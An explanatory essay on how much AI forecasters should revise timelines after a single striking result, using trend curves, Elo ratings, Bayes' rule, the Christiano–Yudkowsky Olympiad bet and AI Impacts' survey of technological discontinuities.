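# How much forecasters should update on one dramatic AI demonstration

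## What one demonstration can show about a trend

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually attach a date or a probability to a milestone, such as a program first running a research project from start to finish without help. Researchers, investors and governments plan around these forecasts and have to revise their plans as news comes in. Most of that news is minor, but occasionally there is a *headline result*, a single AI achievement that draws wide attention and that people take as evidence about future progress.

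Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2040, and then sees a headline result that they did not expect for years. The date may have to move, but it is hard to know how far. The right change could be ten years, six months or nothing, depending on what produced the surprise, and the amount of press coverage is a poor guide.

Five results from the past three decades show how much demonstrations vary in what they reveal about a trend. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 fifteen months earlier, and IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, reports that he called the machine "far stronger than anybody expected". In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers), won ImageNet, a yearly photograph-recognition contest. With five guesses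 allowed per picture, AlexNet missed on 16.4% of pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. The contest's history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls that year a turning point.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about a decade away. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a program trained only to predict the next word of a text. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, and people were surprised that OpenAI had achieved this mostly by making an earlier system much bigger. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's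 *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in test scores over the company's previous best model, and Anthropic decided against a general release.

### Metric, data points, curve

A forecaster can tell whether a result broke a trend only after establishing what the trend was. A *trend* consists of a metric, some data points and a curve. The metric is a quantity measured the same way over time, such as the share of pictures a program gets wrong. The data points are the dated measurements, and the curve is the line a forecaster draws through them and extends into the future.

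A forecaster who has a trend curve can measure a surprise in *years ahead of trend*, meaning how much earlier the result came than the extended curve implied. If the curve put a score at 2030 and a program reached it in 2026, the program was four years ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, also measures surprises in years of past progress. A result many years ahead of trend is a *discontinuity*, and the group's survey of technological history counts those of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) acknowledges that extending the curve takes judgment.

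Deciding how far ahead of a trend one demonstration is takes a lot of judgment. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) summarizes a survey that includes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace used Royal Navy warships to represent the earlier trend. If their sizes are extended along a straight line or an exponential curve, the *Great Eastern* came roughly 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it rises without limit, and by that measure the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

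Whether a model looks above trend also depends on which other models are included. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models and found it above their trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam plotted it with other companies' models and concluded that Anthropic had merely gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The blogger thezvi reported Naam's result in *Claude Mythos #3* and noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the analysis is meaningful. Whoever is right about the numbers, the two comparisons measure different things, and a forecaster whose milestone is "some company builds X" needs the one that includes all the companies.

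How clearly Mythos Preview departs from the trend depends on the metric, even within computer security. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That estimate comes mostly from tests of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws, because reported flaws had increased sharply but so had spending on the search for them.

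Anyone can invent a metric on which a new product has no predecessors, but such a metric is useless for judging whether the product broke a trend. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which on paper is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts sets these cases aside, and forecasters should be equally wary of headlines about "the first AI to" do some narrowly described thing. They should compare the AI with whatever did the most similar job before.

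### The Elo scale

For chess and Go the usual metric is the *Elo rating*, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players gives the expected score. The physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised it. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. So the stronger player should take about 64% of the points. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure. Over a hundred games this could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses; the rating does not distinguish between them. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*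 explains. Only gaps carry meaning, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change nothing.

The Elo scale matters for forecasting because match results are misleading to plot and can make steady progress look sudden. For example, suppose a program gains 50 Elo points every year and always plays the same champion, whose rating stays constant. Eight years before it draws level, it is 400 Elo points behind and can expect to score 9% of the points in a match. Two years before, it can expect 36% and will probably lose a match. Two years after, it can expect 64% and will probably win. Newspapers would report that a machine that could not beat the champion now can, even though its Elo rating rose at the same rate throughout.

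### Five explanations for a surprise

In an invented example, a yearly contest scores the best new program, and the scores for the first five years are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The trend is a straight line that rises ten points a year, which puts year 6 at 90, year 9 at 120 and year 17 at 200, the forecaster's milestone. Human experts score 85. In year 6 the winning program makes headlines.

| Explanation | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year in which programs reach 200 |
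|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 17 |
| Level jump | 80 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 14 |
| Slope change | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 8 |
| Unobserved trend | 80 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 10 |
| Error or luck | 80 | 120 | 100 | 110 | 17 |

A *threshold crossing* is a steady trend passing a point that people care about. The score in year 6 is 90, as expected from the curve, and it makes headlines because it is above the threshold of 85. A forecaster who already had the curve has no reason to change the predicted date. One who had never seen it may learn a lot from the event about where the programs stand, but could have learned the same thing a year earlier by looking up the scores. Deep Blue is an obvious candidate for this explanation, because a steadily improving chess machine would at some point beat the world champion for the first time.

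In the other four rows the program scores 120, three years ahead of trend.

In a *level jump*, performance makes a one-time gain and then improves at its old rate. Engineers might find a trick that every program can adopt only once, or a company might spend ten times the usual budget and be unable to multiply it by ten again. The scores then rise to 130 and 140. The program's lead stays at three years, so the milestone moves from year 17 to year 14.

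A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If programs now gain 40 points a year, they reach 200 in year 8, only two years after the surprise. This possibility worries or excites people most, and it is why the same 40-point gain can justify revising a forecast by three years or by nine. Anthropic took it seriously for Mythos Preview in its *System Card*. The company measured an upward bend in its models' progress but wrote that it did not know whether future models would stay on the steeper trend.

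An *unobserved trend* is steady progress that was already under way but that nobody had measured, published or connected to the ability that surprised people. In the invented series, suppose a private laboratory working on a different design scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in years 1 to 5 without entering the contest, then entered in year 6 and scored 120. The laboratory improved by 20 points every year, but people who had watched only the contest saw the record jump by 40 points and then start rising twice as fast as before.

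The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, roughly fits this pattern. Ships had held the record for the fastest crossing, and their speed had increased gradually for about eighty years. The new aircraft averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. But aircraft had been improving since 1903, as Grace points out, and they were missing from the chart of ocean crossings only because none could yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Once aircraft could fly far enough, sixteen years of progress in speed appeared on the chart all at once. Someone who had plotted the range and speed of aircraft need not have been very surprised.

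That leaves *error or luck in the measurement*. The true ability in year 6 is 90, and something pushed the score up to 120: a mistake in the marking, or test questions that had leaked into the material from which the program learned. The next program scores 100 and the old curve carries on. (If the chart shows only the record to date, the mistake is harder to spot. The line sits flat at 120 until year 9, and people start to write about a slowdown.)

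Short tests can mislead even when they are honest. Deep Blue scored 3½ points from six games against Kasparov, or 58%, which FIDE's table converts into a lead of 57 Elo points. Had Kasparov won the deciding sixth game, Deep Blue would have scored 42%, and the same table would have put it 57 points behind. That one game changed the estimate by 114 points, more than the whole gap in the worked example above, so the match was a crude measure of strength. Anthropic also had to give Mythos Preview's overall score with wide error bars, in this case because few existing tests were hard enough for it.

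### Why the first surprising score settles so little

Four of the table's five rows have the same number, 120, for year 6, so a forecaster cannot tell from that number whether to expect the milestone in year 8 or year 17. Only threshold crossing is easy to confirm or reject on the day of the demonstration, given a decent record of the metric, because it is the only case where the new score lies on the old curve.

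Waiting for more scores helps, but slowly. Suppose that ordinary luck moves any score by up to ten points either way, so that a 30-point error would need a larger cause, such as leaked questions. A score of 135 in year 7 would then rule out both a mere mistake and a rise of 40 points a year. It would still fit both a level jump and the private laboratory's line, which reach the milestone four years apart. By year 8, the ranges of scores that fit each would barely touch. The invented series makes the two easier to tell apart, because its past is perfectly straight and it assumes a single, easily detected size of slope change. A real slope change might take progress from ten points a year to thirteen, which would take far longer to tell from a level jump.

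The explanations can also occur together. On the contest's chart, the private laboratory's entry looks like both a level jump and a slope change. The chart alone cannot show whether the laboratory began progressing at a new rate in year 6 or had been progressing at that rate for years. If the trend is old, a forecaster can get its slope now from earlier data points in a laboratory's files or a neighboring field's journals. If the rate has only just changed, the forecaster will have to wait for results from programs that do not exist yet to measure the new slope.

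Forecasters can gather other evidence without waiting. Repeating the test on fresh questions exposes most errors. Accounts of the money, computing hardware and staff behind the result can suggest whether its makers could do the same again next year. This evidence is unlikely to rule out all but one of the explanations in the table, and forecasters seldom have two years to spare before they must publish a date. In the meantime they have to give each explanation a probability, and how far they revise the date depends on those probabilities.

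## From one result to a revised forecast

Forecasters who have given each explanation a probability can revise those probabilities with *Bayes' rule*, a theorem that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10%, for instance, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For two rival explanations, A and B, the rule is

odds of A to B after the result = odds of A to B before it × likelihood ratio

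The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A forecaster might start with a 10% chance that progress in some field has permanently sped up. A program then scores well above trend, and the forecaster judges such a score four times as likely if progress has sped up as if it has not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:9 by this ratio of 4 gives odds of 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

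The formula does not include how impressive a result is. A threshold crossing is about equally probable whether or not progress is about to speed up, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A dull result can change them much more. If one explanation implies that scores on an obscure test will stay flat for years and another implies that they will climb, a rise of a few points that gets no press coverage might multiply the odds by ten.

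People who use the rule often count evidence in *bits*. A likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits, and 8 is three.

The hard part is judging how probable the result was under each explanation. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games with unusually little practice. Christiano expects steady improvement in fields where many people are working hard, while Yudkowsky expects more abrupt advances. Yudkowsky wrote that if the reports were true, EfficientZero falsified Christiano's view.

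Christiano replied that the result was not very improbable if progress was gradual. The program seemed to need about a quarter of the practice that the previous best method did, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought a fourfold and a twofold gain. If DeepMind had already made a similar effort on the same problem and failed, Christiano would have given a big advance by a new team only a 10–20% chance, and would have counted it as evidence against gradual progress. So the likelihood ratio for the same fourfold gain depended on how hard people had already tried.

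### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A milestone is 20 years away if the old trend continues. A level jump would bring it four years closer, and a doubled slope would halve the wait. Before seeing any new result, a forecaster assigns *prior* probabilities of 0.90 to the ordinary trend, 0.07 to a level jump and 0.03 to a doubled slope. (The history of other technologies is one possible source for the 0.07.) Then a program produces a result at least four years ahead of trend.

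With more than two explanations, the forecaster multiplies each explanation's prior by the chance of the result if that explanation is true, adds up the products, and divides each product by the total. This gives the revised probabilities, or *posteriors*.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of such a result | Product | Posterior | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trend with noise | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 20 |
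| Level jump | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.42 | 16 |
| Slope doubled | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 10 |

The products add up to 0.099, so the forecaster had given such a result about a 10% chance. The ordinary trend is still the most likely single explanation, even though it gave the result only a one-in-twenty chance, because the forecaster started out thinking it much more probable than the alternatives.

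The revision looks bigger or smaller depending on which summary the forecaster publishes. The mean wait falls from 19.4 years to 17.1, a change few people would notice. The median falls from 20 years to 16, because the ordinary trend no longer has more than half the probability. The chance that the milestone arrives within ten years quadruples, from 3% to 12%. A government that has to be ready for an early arrival should care most about that chance.

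### Which of the numbers matter most

Few forecasters could justify a prior of 0.07 over one of 0.14, or a likelihood of 0.4 over one of 0.8, so the table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time. Where a prior goes up, the prior for the ordinary trend goes down by the same amount.

| Change to the example | Mean wait before | Mean wait after | Chance within ten years, after |
|---|---|---|---|
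| None | 19.4 | 17.1 | 12% |
| Chance of result on ordinary trend 0.01 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 19% |
| Chance of result on ordinary trend 0.20 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 5% |
| Prior for level jump 0.14 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 9% |
| Prior for doubled slope 0.06 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 22% |
| Chance of result after level jump 0.90 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 10% |
| Chance of result with doubled slope 0.80 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 22% |

The mean depends most on how often the ordinary trend produces results like this one. The forecaster should bring the mean forward by four years if that happens one time in a hundred, but by only about eight months if it happens one time in five. Forecasters also have a better chance of checking this rate than the other inputs, because they can look up how often earlier results in the same field ran four years ahead before the old trend resumed.

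Doubling either the prior or the likelihood of the doubled slope raises the chance of an early arrival from 12% to 22%. Giving more weight to a level jump lowers that chance, because a level jump would also explain the surprise but, in this example, still leaves the milestone 16 years away.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three, to 0.025, 0.3 and 0.2, would leave the posteriors unchanged. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations on the list. This forecaster left out the unobserved trend, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and no result can raise that probability.

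### What a quiet year is worth

The same forecaster must also update if no surprising result comes. The probability of no surprise is 0.95 on the ordinary trend, 0.4 after a level jump and 0.6 with a doubled slope. The same calculation then gives posteriors of about 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The mean wait rises from 19.4 years to 19.7, and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 3% to 2%.

These small changes balance the large one. A surprise has a 9.9% chance and would bring the mean forward by 2.33 years; the absence of a surprise has a 90.1% chance and would push the mean back by 0.26 years, or about three months. Multiply each change by its chance, and both come to 0.23. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general principle: a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must go with a large chance of weak evidence in the other. For a hypothesis H and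 a possible result E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E happens) + P(not E) × P(H if E does not happen)

The left-hand side is what the forecaster believes today, and the right-hand side is the average of what the forecaster might believe tomorrow. If the two differ, something is wrong with today's forecast. A forecaster who moves dates earlier after every success but doesn't move them later in quiet years will drift toward earlier dates regardless of how AI progresses. A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next year should predict it now.

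Christiano relied on the same principle in the argument about EfficientZero. One surprising advance is evidence against gradual progress, but forecasters must weigh it against all the times researchers made only modest gains. Critics who collect events that Christiano would have given a 10% chance do little to strengthen their case unless they gave those events a higher chance themselves and accepted a worse forecasting score each time something boring happened instead.

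The formula also limits how much a result can raise the probability of any hypothesis. If the forecaster gave the result probability p, the most it can multiply that probability by is 1/p. In the worked example p was 0.099, so no hypothesis could have become more than about ten times as likely, and the doubled slope became four times as likely. A result that the forecaster was 95% sure of can multiply a hypothesis's probability by about 1.05 at most.

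### When the task may only have been easy

People often respond to a headline result by arguing that the task was easier than expected, and that the result is little evidence of how fast AI is progressing. On this view, a computer's victory at Go is mainly evidence about how hard Go is.

The reply can be correct, and Bayes' rule can account for it. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI is advancing faster than most people believe and, independently, a 20% chance that some famous task is easier than they believe. The chance that a program succeeds at the task this year is 5% if neither is true, 50% if exactly one is true and 80% if both are. If a program succeeds, the probability of fast progress and the probability that the task was easy both rise from 20% to 50%, because the success alone cannot show which was responsible.

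If specialists then study the task and establish that it was easy, the probability of fast progress falls back to 29%, which reverses most of the earlier increase. Before they checked, the calculation already included the possibility that the task was easy, and the probability still rose to 50%.

Conservation of expected evidence rules out using the reply selectively. In the same example, a failure would have lowered the probability of fast progress from 20% to 11%. A forecaster who treats failures as a sign that AI is slow and successes as a sign that tasks are easy will only ever revise the forecast toward slower progress. A forecaster could consistently ignore both, but then the forecast does not rest on AI results, and the forecaster should be able to name some other observation that would change it.

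The reply has another problem. If experts overestimated how hard one task was, they may have overestimated others for the same reasons, and the milestone could be one of them. It would then arrive sooner than forecast even if AI were progressing no faster than they expected.

### Two forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky later provided a real numerical example. They looked for a near-term prediction they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. About 8% win gold.

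*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Christiano put the probability that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem of a contest, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

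The bet took its time limit from the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a public proposal to build a gold-winning AI. The proposal's conditions were stricter than the bet's in two ways: the AI had to read the problems and write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and its makers had to release it as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule from the start, because it could make the prediction fail even if the ability existed.

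Before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave more of the terms in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Both formal proofs and proofs in ordinary language would count. There would be no partial credit, and developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best.

In July 2025 two companies reached the gold-medal standard. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems perfectly within the time limit. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, a silver, after experts translated the problems into formal language and the computers ran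 for two to three days.

OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and OpenAI ran its own evaluation and had three former medalists mark each proof.

The results met Christiano's terms. Both models earned full marks on five problems, so the results did not depend on partial credit. Manifold resolved *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* as a yes on December 9, with Christiano's agreement. Christiano's other prediction was correct, since no AI solved the sixth and hardest problem in 2025.

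Google's model would not have earned gold under the Grand Challenge's own rules. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion among Lean users, Thaman, Xu and Ad Astra (2025) observed that the model was proprietary and had not used Lean. The July result would then have counted as a small success for Christiano, which is a good reason to settle the terms before the result comes in.

### Why the gold medal was worth one bit

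Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%. The likelihood ratio was therefore 2, or one bit, in Yudkowsky's favor. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally should then have given Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67% and Christiano's 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. That is roughly an eighth of a bit, and would have raised the onlooker's weight on Christiano's view from 50% to 52%.

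Yudkowsky gained only one bit because he, like Christiano, had put the probability of a gold medal below 50%. A forecast of 64% would have gained him three bits, but he would have lost about 1.35 bits if no gold had come. Christiano invited him to name a higher number in advance because forecasters can't get credit for a bold prediction without having risked that loss.

Even a one-bit update was arguably too large. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a ratio nearer 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. Each person's forecast reflected a few hours of thought about a field in which Christiano had never worked. The forecasts also hardly tested the deeper disagreement. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, and there was almost no trend to extend, so a belief in steady progress in crowded fields did not imply much about it.

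Christiano expected the gold medal to matter more for forecasts about AI itself, and wrote in the 2022 post that it might raise the probability of *transformative AI* by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) This would move the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is again 2. If the chance of gold was 8%, conservation of expected evidence implies that Christiano should have lowered the probability of transformative AI from 25% to 23.7% if no AI had won gold.

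Christiano added that the change would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Much of the news had also arrived before July 2025. At one point before the results came out, the Manifold market stood at 45% for a gold medal. A forecaster who followed the market and used Christiano's conditional probabilities for transformative AI, 40% with a gold medal and 23.7% without, would already have been at 31%. The medal would then have added nine points rather than fifteen.

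Commenters on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) disagreed about how much there was to learn from the result. One wrote that the headline result was no update for anyone paying attention. Another pointed out that the market had put the chance of a gold medal at about 40% just before the announcement. Seeing an event to which a forecaster gave probability p can make a hypothesis at most 1/p times as probable. Someone who had been 95% sure of a gold medal therefore had almost nothing to revise, while for someone at 40%, a hypothesis could have become up to two and a half times as probable.

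### What else the same medal could show

A likelihood ratio compares particular hypotheses, so the same medal gives different ratios for different questions. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) asked whether AI had gained a new mathematical ability, above all the ability to solve problems creatively. It gave AlphaProof, Google's specialized proof-writing system, a 70% chance of gold, but expected almost all of those wins to come from long, mechanical proofs that would reveal nothing new. It gave language models only a 5% chance of producing a creative solution or solving one of the two problems that are usually the hardest.

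The IMO problems did little to distinguish a model with modest new abilities from one with none. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Five of the problems were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. So a model with no new abilities could probably have solved the five easier problems, and one with modest new abilities would still have failed the sixth. Both would have scored 35, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

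Forecasters who argue that a result came from easy tasks need to check how difficult the tasks were. Here, the difficulty ratings showed that the 2025 Olympiad exam was unusually favorable to AI. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) argues that how the models won may have been better evidence than the medal. The 2024 silver had come from systems built for mathematics, while the 2025 models were general language models working without tools. OpenAI credited general-purpose training methods. If those methods also work outside mathematics, the result is relevant to a much wider range of forecasts.

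A skeptic in the comments on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* replied that proofs are easy to check compared with most real work, so a training method that succeeds only where answers can be checked would have produced the same gold medal as one that succeeds everywhere. This is in effect a claim that the likelihood ratio is one, meaning the medal is not evidence for either kind of method over the other.

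## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Forecasters can start estimating the prior probability of a jump from a *base rate*, which is how often jumps have happened in comparable past cases. AI Impacts spent at least four years looking for jumps in the history of technology, partly to find such a rate for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the price of books.

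### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

To find examples of discontinuous progress, AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google for images of graphs that rise abruptly. This produced about ninety suggestions, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and the group has yet to finish with around fifty of them. Its choice of which to pursue depended a good deal on what data it could find.

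For each trend the researchers estimated the past rate of progress, usually by treating the trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then converted every new record into years. In AI Impacts' own example, the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the new record is 95 years ahead of trend:

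years ahead = (new record − last record) / past gain per year − years since last record

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *moderate* if it is between ten and a hundred years and *large* if it is a hundred or more. A discontinuity is *robust* if a researcher judged the new record to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A record far from the best-guess line may still not be a robust discontinuity, because the earlier data may be so sparse or erratic that many other lines fit equally well.

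The formula also gives very large numbers when earlier progress was slow. The Eiffel Tower (1889) was roughly 10,000 years ahead of trend in the series of tallest structures ever built, mainly because that record had hardly risen since the pyramids. Grace did not count this jump as robust, but did count the tower's 54-year jump in the series of tallest structures standing at the time.

### What they found

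Of the 38 trends, 20 contained discontinuities of ten years or more, for a total of 88. Of these 88, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Those 14 came from ten events, because a single event can set records in several trends at once.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
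| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 230 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
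| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Working temperature | 140 |

On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust jumps, but these accounted for about 14% of all progress. Earlier in the investigation, AI Impacts had described the base rate as extremely low, based on about five verified examples. By 2020, Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than that, though still not very common.

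AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. However, they studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would lower the figures. The data also contain errors, and Grace expects more to turn up, but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

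Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation, includes the same warning about selection. Sempere noticed the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such jumps happen. Sempere suggests that working through a list of the branches of engineering would give a better base rate.

Sempere put the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead of its time, where AI Impacts had about 400. Sempere measured length instead of weight or capacity, and counted the years until a longer ship appeared, in 1899. So two careful people can agree that a ship was extraordinary and differ tenfold on how extraordinary. The record for traveling around the world is just as sensitive to method. If progress means hours saved, Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend. If it means halvings of the time, Gagarin was 27.5 years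 ahead. (The first method eventually predicts journeys that take less than no time.)

### How ship size loses its jumps

The Royal Navy's largest warships are the clearest case of jumps that depend on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lists eleven discontinuities in their tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, if growth was first linear and then exponential. The biggest was HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled ship of 1860, at 77 years. But a hyperbola fits the data well:

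tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants chosen to match the past. On this curve none of the eleven is even ten years ahead of trend, and *Warrior* is nine years ahead.

The curve also reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 could be at most nine years ahead of it, however large. This is why the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was only 11 years ahead in tonnage.

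A forecaster who used the hyperbola would not have been surprised by the *Great Eastern*, but would then have expected ships of unlimited size within a decade or so. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Forecasters can often find a curve that fits a past jump, but they should check what else it predicts before they trust it.

### What tended to follow a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation "at a glance" and advises checking it before relying on it. If it holds, a jump is evidence that more fast progress may follow.

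Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* shows the record rising from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. AI Impacts puts the rate from 1986 onward at 5.7 kelvin a year. That average includes the jump, but progress stayed fast afterward, with the record rising from 93 kelvin to more than 130 over the next six years, or about 6 kelvin a year.

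At the new rate, another gain of 58 kelvin would have equaled only ten years of progress. Because AI progresses quickly, even a very big advance may equal only a few years of progress, so a scarcity of ten-year jumps in AI does not mean that the field's advances are small.

In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the record had been rising by 16 miles an hour per year before this jump, and rose by 129 per year up to 1965. Excluding the jump itself, the later rate is still around 100 miles an hour per year.

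Other jumps were followed by little or only brief further progress. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids, which raised the height record to 146.5 meters in about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* was one ambitious engineer's project and lost money. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it had a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. When a jump happens because somebody was willing to pay for something extreme, forecasters have little reason to expect faster progress afterwards. They had more reason to expect it after the new superconductor, which belonged to a family of materials that other researchers could go on exploring.

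The figure of fourteen in fifteen is the share of rate changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that came with a rate change. Of the 20 trends with jumps, fourteen (70%) had a rate change at one of their jumps. But those trends had 88 jumps in total, and as few as fourteen of these may have coincided with a rate change, so the share for individual jumps could be as low as 16%.

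Some of the connection also comes from AI Impacts' method. The researchers switched to a faster trend line only after two surprising records in a row, so if progress suddenly became much faster and stayed fast, the first record or two would count as jumps.

### Jumps in features and jumps in usefulness

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they matched what people were trying to achieve. A *feature* is something desirable that is not the main purpose, like the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* comes close to the purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Among metrics for products, 13 of the 16 features had at least one jump (81%), compared with 2 of the 6 performance proxies (33%). Features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while performance proxies averaged 0.3, and none of them had a large jump.

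Six trends is a small sample. If the two kinds of metric were equally prone to jumps, chance would produce a gap this wide in this direction about one time in twenty. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because several of the features are versions of the same thing, such as four ways of listing the tallest structures.

There is an economic reason to expect jumps in performance without jumps in value for money. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the much better gun would also have a much higher price. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight, but AI Impacts found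 no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak.

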